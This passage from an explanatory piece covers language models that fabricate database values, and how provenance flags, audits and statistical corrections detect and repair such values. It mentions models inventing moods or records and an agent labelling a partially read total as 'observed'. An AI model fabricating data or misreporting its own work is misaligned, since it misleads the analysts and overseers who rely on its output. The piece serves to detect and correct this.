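Marking a fabricated value when a pipeline stores it is much easier than finding it later, because the source, the tool's error messages and the model's name are still available at the time of storage. Provenance is the record of where a value came from and how it was processed. An imputation flag is a small part of that record, and statistical agencies have long had rules for such flags.

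### The rules for official statistics

In *Data Editing and Imputation of Item Nonresponse*, the US National Center for Education Statistics requires all imputed values on a data file to be "clearly identified as such". Under its guideline, the flag should have its own field, name the imputation method and never be blank. A blank flag could mean that somebody observed the value, or that nobody filled in the flag.

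NCES also requires documentation of how much imputed data went into its published estimates. It warns that leaving missing values out of a total implicitly imputes zero for each one, as happened with the half-read revenue file.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006), which apply to all federal surveys, require agencies to add codes for aspects of data quality such as missing data. They recommend identifying every imputed value and using separate codes for missing values and for cases where no entry is expected. They also advise against using blanks or zeros as codes for missing data, because people confuse them with real data.

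The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C2* also mentions keeping the unedited value in the file next to the imputed one, so that a user can undo the imputation. It lists this and flags that name the method as examples of what procedures might include, not as strict requirements. None of these rules binds a company that fills its own customer database.

### A month without prices

The US Consumer Price Index, the main measure of American inflation, has a disclosed gap for October 2025. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from surveying October's prices. The Bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that its tables show a dash for October, with a footnote giving the reason. To calculate November's figures, however, the Bureau needed October values, so it carried forward the last prices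 it had collected.

This caused a lasting error in rents. The Bureau divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys one each month, so it surveys each panel every six months. It takes the sixth root of a panel's six-month change as that month's change in rent. For the October panel, it copied the rents from April, which made both the six-month change and October's change zero. November's figure came from a different panel, so it didn't make up for the missing increase.

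On the day of the November release, economists had to work some of this out for themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that the figures implied almost no increase in housing costs in October. The inflation analyst Omair Sharif, quoted in econjared's *November CPI comes in a lot cooler*, concluded that only an assumption of zero could produce the published averages. The dash showed that October was missing, but not what the Bureau had used in its place.

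Once the Bureau of Labor Statistics had explained the method, analysts could predict how the error would end. In January, Haver Analytics' *A Dodgy CPI Rent Reading for November* (2026) forecast that the rent index would catch up in April, when the skipped panel was next due to be surveyed. The index then rose by 0.49% in April, after 0.10% in February and 0.16% in March. In May, the Bureau published a recalculation using alternative fills. Annual rent inflation in the recalculation was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points higher than the published rate from October to March, and nearly the same in April.

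Because October had no published value, users could also choose a fill to suit their purpose, or choose none:

- The Treasury needed an index value for its inflation-linked bonds. According to Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025), it used a formula based on average inflation over the previous year.
- The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes a separate inflation measure called the PCE index, averaged the September and November values, WKZO reported.
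- The Cleveland Fed's *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025) split the two-month change evenly between October and November.
- The New York Fed's *Seeing Through the Shutdown's Missing Inflation Data* (2026) used a model that can handle gaps. Its economists left out the October PCE value because they knew it was an interpolation.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) for October 2026 gives no overall 12-month inflation rate because there is no October 2025 index to compare with. An analyst who wants a rate has to choose a value for the missing index. The Treasury's value gives 3.7%, while assuming that prices didn't change between September and October 2025 gives 3.9%.

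The Bureau discloses much less about the individual prices it imputes in ordinary months. Northern Trust's *The Case of Missing Prices* criticizes the Bureau for not revealing which readings are imputed, or how many. The Bureau does publish its imputation methods. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reports that a less precise method, which uses prices from other areas, produced 36% of imputed prices in August 2025, compared with 9% in February. These are shares of the imputed prices, so p can't be calculated from them.

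Outsiders therefore depend on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own tests. Its *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) reports a simulation of dropping three cities from the survey. The annual inflation rate, rounded as published, stayed the same in 52 of 77 months and moved by a tenth of a percentage point in the other 25. That is reassuring about the national rate, but the Bureau didn't test the effect on local or item-level indexes.

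### A record for each cell

What a provenance flag must record depends on how people will use the data. An analyst who wants to exclude guesses needs to know only whether each value was observed or inferred. Someone who wants to fill the gaps needs to know why they exist. Trying again makes sense if a server failed, but is unnecessary if the field doesn't apply. If the document never contained the value, trying again only gives the model another chance to invent one.

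| Entry | Contents | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| State | Observed, inferred, not applicable, not found, or source failed | Leaving out guesses and retrying failures |
| Original state | Why the value was missing, if the model then guessed | Studying the missingness mechanism |
| Passage | The supporting words, or their location | Checking the value without rereading the document |
| Model and version | Also the version of the prompt and form | Finding every cell that a faulty version wrote |
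| Time | When the pipeline read the source | Comparing with outages and later corrections |
| Confidence | A probability, if somebody has tested it | Deciding which values to check first |

The flag needs the second entry to preserve the reason the value was missing. "Inferred" describes how the value was produced, and in a single entry it would overwrite that reason. An analyst could then no longer distinguish guesses made after a server failure from guesses about calls that nobody transcribed.

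A confidence score belongs in the record only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the values scored 0.9 are correct. It is better to omit an untested score, because readers could mistake it for a measured accuracy rate.

Without a flag, ticket 2 looks like this in the database:

```json
{
  "ticket": 2,
  "priority": "high",
  "earlier_contacts": 3,
  "sentiment": "frustrated"
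}
```

With a flag, and with made-up names for the model and the pipeline, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "ticket": 2,
  "priority": "high",
  "earlier_contacts": 3,
  "sentiment": null,
  "sentiment_guess": "frustrated",
  "sentiment_flag": {
    "state": "inferred",
    "original_state": "not_found",
    "passage": null,
    "model": "example-model-2.1",
    "pipeline": "tickets-v14",
    "read_at": "2026-11-16T09:42:00Z",
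    "confidence": null
  }
}
```

The guess has its own field, so anyone who counts the entries under "sentiment" automatically leaves it out. A company that doesn't need the guess can drop that field and record the state as "not_found".

### Why the model's own label needs checking

The pipeline's software can record the model, the version and the time automatically. The state is harder to record because the obvious method is to ask the model, which may be wrong about its own work. For example, the agent that read only part of the revenue file would have mistakenly labelled its total "observed".

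Software can check several of these labels:

- It accepts "observed" only if the quoted passage is in the source.
- It sets "source failed" from the tool's error status, and compares the number of rows received with the number expected.
- It rejects "not applicable" if another field contradicts it, for example if a customer with no cancellation date has the status "cancelled".

People can disagree about whether a passage supports a value. If a customer wrote "this is the third time I've asked", one reader would call the value "frustrated" observed and another would call it inferred. If the flag records the passage, an analyst can apply one rule to all such cases.

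Labels help even when some are wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 values are guesses, and the model labels 80% of the guesses and 2% of the real values as "inferred". Excluding the values labelled "inferred" removes 400 guesses and 190 real values, so the fabricated share of the data falls from 5% to about 1.1%. But the remaining 100 guesses are labelled "observed", which gives an analyst more reason to trust them than if the column had no labels. An audit should therefore sample the values labelled "observed" separately.

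### Formats that already exist

Several existing standards cover parts of this record.

The DDI Alliance's standard for describing survey data has an imputation element, but in the standard's examples this element applies to a whole variable. One example reads "This variable contains values that were derived by substitution." An analyst can learn from such a note that the column contains imputed values, but not which ones they are.

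PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes how something was produced in terms of entities, activities and agents. Ticket 2's sentiment could be an entity, the extraction run an activity and the language model an agent. PROV can describe a single cell or a whole file. It has no term for "the source doesn't support this", so a company would have to add one.

HL7's FHIR standard, a widely used format for exchanging health records, comes closest to what is needed for missing values. Its codes for absent data distinguish, among other things, a test nobody performed, a question nobody asked and a value that doesn't apply. A FHIR test result may give a reason for absence only if it has no value. That rule is sensible, but it means a model that writes "normal" into the record also removes the reason for the gap. The clinic in the earlier example needed that reason to decide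 whom to test.

HL7 also has a label for information that an AI system asserted, but the label doesn't record whether the source supported that information. If a model fills in a whole form, the label applies both to a blood pressure it copied correctly and to one it made up.

C2PA is an industry standard for media such as photos and videos. It attaches a signed statement to a file, which can record that AI produced the content and reveal later changes. This suits a picture shared as a file, but values copied from a file into a database lose the signed statement.

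### The EU's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), so the grace period has just ended. The European Commission has also announced a voluntary Code of Practice that offers practical steps (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

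It is unclear whether the duty applies to a single value in a table. The article refers to text and doesn't mention tables or fields. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, the Commission's guidelines cover partly AI-generated text but exempt standard editing such as spelling correction. The Act also exempts systems that don't substantially alter the data a user gives them. This exemption arguably covers copying a stated mood into a form but not inventing one. But a provider would have to know which moods the model had invented to apply the distinction.

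Even a broad reading of the duty would do little for the ticket database. The mark has to show that AI generated the content, which is true of every sentiment the model wrote, with or without a transcript, so the mark doesn't record R. A statistical watermark wouldn't work either, because it needs a long run of words and the field holds only one word. The duty also falls on the model's provider, while the company's own software controls what reaches the database.

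### How flags disappear

A flag that starts out correct can still get lost in ordinary data processing.

An analyst who joins the tickets to a customer table often selects only the columns that seem useful and drops the flag. If the flags are in a separate table, a ticket with no matching entry gets a blank flag, which is easy to read as "nothing unusual here". The rule against blank flags prevents this misreading.

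**Exports.** A CSV file has no place for nested records, cell colours or comments, so software that converts the JSON record above to CSV may drop the whole flag. Numeric codes survive the export, but a program that doesn't know that −9 means "not found" will include it in the average.

**Calculations.** An average of 2,000 values can't carry a separate flag for each one. It can report the share that was inferred, such as "29% frustrated, 12% of values inferred". This is more informative than marking a result as inferred if any of its inputs was, which soon marks almost everything. If 5% of cells are inferred and a score uses ten of them, about 40% of scores contain at least one inferred value. For a sum of money, the share should be weighted by amount, because 2% of the invoices could account for 40% of the revenue. Each subgroup's result should also include its own share, or a region where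 the model guessed every value will look like all the others.

People paste a number into a slide or an email without its footnote. A language model that later reads the slide may correctly record the number as observed and cite a passage from it as support. To prevent this, the new record would have to link to the original record as well as to the slide.

Counting the values flagged as inferred before and after each processing step catches many of these losses. If a table has 600 before a step and none afterwards, and the step wasn't supposed to remove them, it has probably lost the flags. Keeping guesses in their own field also limits the damage. If the flag for ticket 2 gets lost, the sentiment column still has a blank, whereas a guess in that column would again look like an observation.

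### What flags cost, and whether anyone uses them

Recording each cell's state takes little storage. At one byte per cell, a million cells take up a megabyte. The pipeline can store the model, version and time once per run and give each cell only a run number.

Quoting the source passage for each value costs more. If a form has 20 fields and each quotation takes 40 tokens, the model writes 800 extra tokens per document, or $4,000 worth for a million documents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. Quotations also copy personal information into another table, which the company then has to protect and perhaps delete if a customer asks. Storing the page and line numbers instead avoids most of these problems, as long as the company keeps the document.

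A more serious objection is that analysts ignore flags. Economists did so for years with the imputed wages that hid part of the union wage gap. The CPI case is more encouraging, but it also shows that people can repeat a number without its caveats. The November report put annual inflation at 2.7%, below the 3.1% that forecasters expected. The president of the New York Fed thought that missing data had lowered the figure, "probably by a tenth or so", The Washington Times (2025) reported, but many people will have seen only the 2.7%.

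Still, a few specialists used the disclosed gap within weeks, and everyone who read their corrections benefited. A company's ticket database has no such outside audience, so its flags may need to work even when nobody checks them. The company can do that by having its standard reports use only observed values and show how many are missing, so an analyst has to ask for the guesses.

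## Can an analysis be repaired?

An analyst can often correct an average or a regression that used fabricated values, but the method depends on what the company kept. If it kept flags showing which values were fabricated, the analyst can delete those values. A random audit can show how wrong the stored values are on average. An analyst who has only the column of stored values can at best calculate a range for the correct result.

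### Deleting the flagged values

Deleting the fabricated values leaves an ordinary missing-data problem. The analyst then has three options, and each needs a different condition to give an unbiased average.

| After deleting the fabricated values | What an unbiased average requires |
|---|---|
| Use only the complete records | Values are missing completely at random |
| Reweight the complete records | Values are missing at random given the variables behind the weights, and every group has some observed values |
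| Fill the gaps by multiple imputation | Values are missing at random given the variables in the imputation model, and that model fits the data |

Suppose a company transcribed 90% of its 4,000 high-priority tickets and 40% of its 6,000 low-priority tickets. Half of the high-priority customers and a fifth of the low-priority ones are frustrated, so the true share of frustrated customers is 32%. Among the 6,000 transcribed tickets, the share is 38%, because high-priority tickets are overrepresented.

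Reweighting counts each transcribed high-priority ticket as 1/0.9 tickets and each transcribed low-priority ticket as 1/0.4. The number of frustrated customers becomes 1,800/0.9 + 480/0.4 = 3,200 out of 10,000, which is the correct 32%. This works because the company chose tickets haphazardly within each priority level. It can't work for a region whose server was down all year, since there are no observed tickets to reweight. If the angriest callers at each priority level refused recording, all three methods would be biased.

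Dropping incomplete records can bias a linear regression slope if missingness depends on the outcome, as it did when Holtdirk and colleagues deleted survey answers according to political ideology. In this test, multiple imputation restored the coverage that dropping records had lost, with intervals 28% wider, but the typical error was almost the same (0.047 against 0.046).

The labour economists Bollinger and Hirsch compared several of these repairs on the imputed wages that understated the union wage gap. They derived a formula that keeps the imputed earners in the sample and corrects the regression for match bias. They compared it with dropping those earners, with and without reweighting the rest, and found reweighting the respondents attractive. Reweighting is also the easiest correction to apply to a language model's imputed values. In the simplest case, a correction that keeps the imputed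 values divides the measured gap by the fraction of values that were not imputed, so a gap of 14 points with 30% of values imputed becomes 14/0.7 = 20. That requires knowing how the imputed values relate to group membership, which can be learned from the Census Bureau's matching rules but not from a language model.

All of these corrections assume that people who didn't report their earnings earn the same on average as respondents with the same characteristics. Bollinger and Hirsch's *Is Earnings Nonresponse Ignorable?* focuses on this assumption because flags alone can't settle whether it is true. Testing it requires the missing earnings from another source. In *Trouble in the Tails?*, Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2015) obtained them by linking survey records to Social Security earnings records. A company could do something similar if, for example, some of its untranscribed callers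 later filled in a satisfaction survey.

### Correcting the average with an audit

Without flags, an analyst doesn't know which values to delete. But if someone has found the true values for a random sample of records, the analyst can estimate the average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for predictions from any machine-learning system. For an average, it works like this:

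1. Calculate the average of the model's values over the records that nobody checked.
2. In the audit sample, calculate the average of the true value minus the model's value.
3. Add the two averages.

Suppose a company has 10,000 unchecked tickets and codes "frustrated" as 1 and any other mood as 0. The model's values average 0.62. In 500 randomly chosen tickets, an auditor finds 51 where the model wrongly recorded frustration and 26 where it missed it. The true value minus the model's value therefore averages (26 − 51)/500 = −0.05, and the corrected share of frustrated tickets is 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57.

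The standard error combines the uncertainty from both averages:

√(variance of the differences/500 + variance of the model's values/10,000).

For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the differences as the share of wrong labels minus the squared bias, which here is 0.154 − 0.0025, or about 0.15. The variance of the model's values is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.24. The standard error is √(0.15/500 + 0.24/10,000), or about 0.018.

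| Estimate | Share frustrated | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.610–0.630 |
| True values of the 500 checked tickets | 0.57 | 0.022 | 0.527–0.613 |
| Corrected with the audit | 0.57 | 0.018 | 0.535–0.605 |

The second row assumes that the model's values in the audit sample also average 0.62. The stored values give the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the corrected estimate. An analyst who ignored the model and used only true values would need about 760 of them, instead of 500, to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

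The saving is larger when most stored values are genuine. If 10% of the values are fabricated and 40% of those are wrong, then 4% of all the values are wrong. If the errors also go equally in both directions, the same 500 checks give a standard error of about 0.010, less than half the standard error from using the 500 true values alone.

Survey statisticians have long known this calculation as the difference estimator, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. It needs no assumption about how good the model is, since a bad model only makes the interval wider. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that earlier correction methods, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, gave valid intervals only under very strong assumptions. One such assumption is that the prediction model matches the true relationship exactly, in which case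 the uncorrected analysis would also have been valid.

#### What can go wrong with the correction

The audited records must be independent of the model. If a company adjusts its prompt until the model does well on the 500 audited tickets, the model will probably make fewer errors on those tickets than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

Song and colleagues used house prices to test what happens when researchers mistakenly correct a model's predictions with its own training data. They trained a model on 2,000 houses and used half of those houses for the correction. Nominal 90% intervals for three of the four regression coefficients contained the true value only 47 to 54% of the time. Coverage returned to about 90% when the researchers kept the correction sample out of training. A company that can't spare a separate sample can use cross-fitting, which trains the model on four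 fifths of the checked records, predicts the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth.

The correction can also make an estimate slightly less precise than the audit alone. In the same study, a model trained on 1,000 separate houses gave an interval for the intercept 3% wider than the one from the checked houses alone. A variant called PPI++ reduces the weight on the model's values when they carry little information, and its interval was 6% narrower. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the model's values and the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. The threshold is 0.04 with 500 checks and 0.24 with 20.

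### An audit that samples some records more heavily

Many analyses need a regression rather than an average, and some records deserve more checks than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for such cases. It replaces each stored value with a pseudo-outcome:

Ỹ = g + (V/π) × (Y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the true value, based on the model's label and the record's other fields. V is 1 if someone checked the record and 0 otherwise, and π is the record's chance of entering the audit. The analyst then uses Ỹ as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

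Suppose g is 0.8 for a customer who was not frustrated, and the company audits one ticket in twenty. If nobody checks this ticket, its pseudo-outcome is 0.8. If someone does, it is 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2. Neither number equals the true value of 0, but their average over possible audits does, because 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−15.2) = 0. The same cancellation happens for any g, so a biased prediction doesn't bias the final estimate in large samples.

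The method requires π to be known and above zero for every record. If auditors never check northern tickets, the audit provides no information about errors in those tickets.

Egami and colleagues show that even highly accurate labels need this correction. In a simulated regression with labels that were 90% accurate, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common misinformation was in a real dataset, using an older model whose labels were 78% accurate. Without correction, the intervals covered the truth 0.6% of the time. With 100 checked documents and the correction, coverage was 96%, and the typical error was 14% smaller than with the checked documents alone. On a toxicity dataset where the labels were only 57% accurate, the correction still gave good coverage but reduced the error by 2%.

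#### Where to look for the errors

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows the value of a flexible audit most clearly. A language model labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not, and a regression on those labels estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more than comparable jobs. After correction, the estimate was about 15%.

The model missed 55% of the remote postings but wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the others as remote. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than the remote jobs it identified, because the model missed single mentions of remote work in long postings, which tend to advertise better-paid jobs. Correcting the labels of the missed jobs eliminated the bias, whereas correcting the false remote labels left it unchanged.

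Someone who checked only the postings labelled "remote" would therefore have thought the label was excellent. A random sample of all postings would include some missed jobs, but only about seven in a hundred, too few to study within each type of job. Farahat instead grouped similar jobs and, within each group, sampled separately from postings with and without the label. With this method, one checked posting can represent 300 others, so a single mistake by the auditor can greatly affect the results.

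Farahat's readers also worked without seeing the salaries. When one person could see them, that person's judgments about remote work varied with pay about three times as steeply, though the evidence for this difference is only suggestive.

These labels were misreadings, since the postings did mention remote work. But fabrication can cause the same pattern. If a model writes "neutral" on every untranscribed ticket, checking only the entries marked "frustrated" will not reveal the fabricated values.

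### The audit has to find the missing truth

An auditor can correct a misread job posting by reading it again. Rereading doesn't help with a fabricated value such as the one for ticket 2, which has no transcript. The auditor has to find the true value somewhere else, for example by phoning the customer or repeating a blood test.

An audit that leaves out the tickets the auditor can't resolve would miss the fabricated moods it is meant to correct. Suppose 30% of the moods are fabricated, so about 150 of the 500 audited tickets have no transcript. If the auditor leaves those out, the other 350 all match their transcripts and the average correction is zero. The analyst would then report the original, wrong average with a standard error of 0.005, and the audit would appear to support it.

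If the company phones the 150 customers, some won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 60% of the untranscribed callers were frustrated, but only 40% of the frustrated ones answer, compared with 80% of the others. Then 43% of those who answer were frustrated. Using that figure for all untranscribed callers would underestimate the overall share of frustrated callers by about 5 percentage points.

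This is missingness not at random (MNAR) in the audit itself. Song and colleagues simulated it by making expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a known price. Every method they tested was biased, including an analysis of the known prices alone, and stronger selection generally made the bias worse. An audit can still correct the estimate when the original values were missing not at random, as long as the audit is random and finds every true value. For example, angry callers may have refused recording, but a company that reaches all 150 callers in its audit can still correct its average.

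An audit is still useful if some customers never answer. If 60 of the 150 don't, moods remain unknown for 12% of the audit sample. The analyst can calculate the share twice, first assuming that none of the 60 was frustrated and then that all were, and report a range 12 percentage points wide, plus sampling error. Using a language model as the auditor wouldn't narrow this range, because it would have to guess the same missing moods.

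### Adding records that a model invented

Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, extended these corrections to whole synthetic records. A language model labelled each real text, then wrote and labelled a similar one. The researchers ran the same regression on the human labels, the model's labels and the synthetic texts. Their method measures how strongly the errors in these regressions are correlated on records with human labels, and uses the model's data only to reduce noise in the human-labelled estimate.

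This method had the lowest error on all eight tasks tested, and cut the mean squared error by more than half when human labels were scarce. Its intervals kept their coverage, although the theory guarantees this only for large samples. Using the model's data alone gave greatly biased results.

The method can't repair a database that contains unmarked invented records, because the analyst has to know which records are real. With the method, though, even invented data can improve an estimate when they are labeled and the analyst has real data to compare them with.

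### When only the column is left

With no flags and no audit, an analyst can still limit the damage by assuming a maximum for the fabricated share. Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, argue that a range is more natural than a single estimate when the data can't determine the answer. Call the stored share Q and the maximum fabricated share λ. An earlier version of that work, Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, gives two ranges:

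- The share in the whole population lies between Q − λ and Q + λ.
- The share among the genuine values lies between (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) and Q/(1 − λ).

Any limit below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1.

Suppose 6,200 of 10,000 stored moods are "frustrated", and at most 1,000 of the 10,000 are fabricated. If 1,000 are fabricated and all of them are "frustrated", then 5,200 of the 9,000 genuine moods are "frustrated", or 58%. If none of the 1,000 is "frustrated", the share is 6,200 of 9,000, or 69%.

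For the whole population, the analyst also has to allow for the true moods of those 1,000 customers. The true total could be as low as 5,200 (52%), if all of them were wrongly recorded as frustrated, or as high as 7,200 (72%), if all of them were frustrated but recorded as something else. The narrower range for genuine values applies to the population only if the fabricated values replaced a random selection of true ones (missing completely at random).

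Losing the flags doubles the width of the population range. For the five tickets at the start, someone with R could place the share of frustrated customers between 20% and 60%, while someone who knows only that two of the five moods are fabricated could place it only between 0% and 80%.

Horowitz and Manski applied their formulas to published American income figures for 1989, which mixed reported and imputed incomes. At most 12.1% of households had missing or incomplete data. According to the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000, but the true share could have been anywhere from 39.4% to 63.6%. The median income could have been anywhere from about $22,000 to $37,300.

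Medians are easier to protect than averages. If at most 10% of call lengths are fabricated, the true median lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the stored column. The true average has no upper limit unless the company knows how long a call can last, because a few missing calls could have been extremely long. The analyst can still find limits for the average of the genuine values by averaging the column without its longest 10% of calls, then without its shortest 10%. For bell-shaped data with a mean of 16 minutes and a standard deviation of 8, the limits are 14.4 and 17.6 minutes.

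#### How much fabrication a conclusion can survive

An analyst who doesn't know the fabricated share can repeat the calculation for several values. This is a sensitivity analysis. With a stored share of 62%, it gives:

| Maximum fabricated share | Range for the population | Range for genuine values |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61–63% | 62–63% |
| 5% | 57–67% | 60–65% |
| 10% | 52–72% | 58–69% |
| 20% | 42–82% | 53–78% |
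| 40% | 22–100% | 37–100% |

The claim that most customers are frustrated holds as long as less than 12% of the column is fabricated. If the fabricated values replaced a random selection of true ones, the claim holds up to 24%. Reporting these thresholds lets readers judge the claim by how much fabrication they suspect, whether 5% or 30%.

Fabricated values can distort comparisons between groups more, because the errors in the two groups can go in opposite directions. If up to 10% of the values in each group are fabricated, a gap of 20 percentage points in the stored data could correspond to a true gap of anywhere from 0 to 40 points. This range requires the 10% limit to hold within each group, not just across the whole dataset.

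These ranges allow for the worst possible fills, which may be too pessimistic. An analyst who is willing to assume more can use the earlier formula for bias:

corrected share = stored share − p × (share among the fills − true share among the missing).

If 10% of moods are fabricated and the model overstates frustration among them by 20 points, the corrected share is 60%; if it overstates by 40 points, the share is 58%. A known-empty test could show what the model tends to write, but the true share among the missing callers would still be an assumption.

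Horowitz and Manski defend choosing a maximum error rate, even though a single estimate doesn't require one, because without a maximum nobody can say how far off the estimate might be. A company can measure this maximum instead of guessing it by checking random records against their sources, which is often possible even when the true values are gone.

### What no correction brings back

All of these methods correct estimates about many records, but they don't recover individual values. After the audit, the company knows that about 57% of its customers were frustrated, but it still doesn't know whether the caller on ticket 2 was one of them. Egami and colleagues list individual classification among the tasks their method isn't suited for. A clinic using the same kind of correction could estimate how many abnormal results are hidden in its database, but it would still have to test the patients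 to learn which of them had those results. If the company deleted its record of the call, or a patient's condition has since changed, the original value may be impossible to recover.

Some fields have no true value to recover, such as the cancellation date of a customer who never cancelled or a representative quotation from an untranscribed call. The difference between the true value and the model's value is undefined for these fields, so the only repair is to delete the entry and record that the field doesn't apply or that no transcript exists.

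When a model has invented whole records, an audit can at least correct the count. If 40 of 500 randomly checked complaints were invented, a database of 10,000 complaints probably contains about 9,200 real ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 8,960 to 9,440. The other 800 or so can't be corrected because they have no true values, and most will stay in the database until someone checks the records individually.
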